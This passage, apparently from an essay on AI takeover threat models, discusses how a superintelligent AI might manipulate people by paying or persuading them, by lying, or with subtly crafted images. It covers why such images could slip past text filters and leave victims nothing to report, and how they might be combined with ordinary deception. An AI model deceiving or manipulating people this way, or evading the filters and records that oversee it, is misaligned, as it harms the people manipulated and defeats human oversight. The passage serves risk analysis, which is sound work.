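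A person whom an AI pays to do a job doesn't have to be mistaken about anything, except perhaps the job's purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to get its early physical work done by hiring or convincing people.

Personal data could make several of these routes more effective. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* warns that AI combined with large amounts of behavioural data is widening the "attack surface of the human mind". It calls this mathematically provable, but experiments on tailoring messages to individuals have had mixed results.

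For most goals, a capable system would have good reason to prefer money, lies and argument to crafted pictures. They take less effort to prepare, can be used to specify complicated actions, and work through a screen of any quality. The system also wouldn't need to solve the hardest problems in neuroscience before using them.

A superintelligence would have more reason to use crafted pictures where ordinary persuasion, deception or payment was blocked. A person who refuses to talk to an AI may still look at its pictures, and a filter that checks text for false claims would miss a faint pattern in a photograph. Payments leave records, and a victim can show a suspicious message to a friend, but a perturbation that nobody notices gives the victim nothing to report. Investigators could still find it by comparing the file with the original. An attacker could also combine a crafted picture with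 an ordinary deception, for instance by making the face in a video call look slightly more trustworthy. Nobody has shown that this works, but even a small effect would be useful, because the attacker would still be persuading the victim mainly through words.
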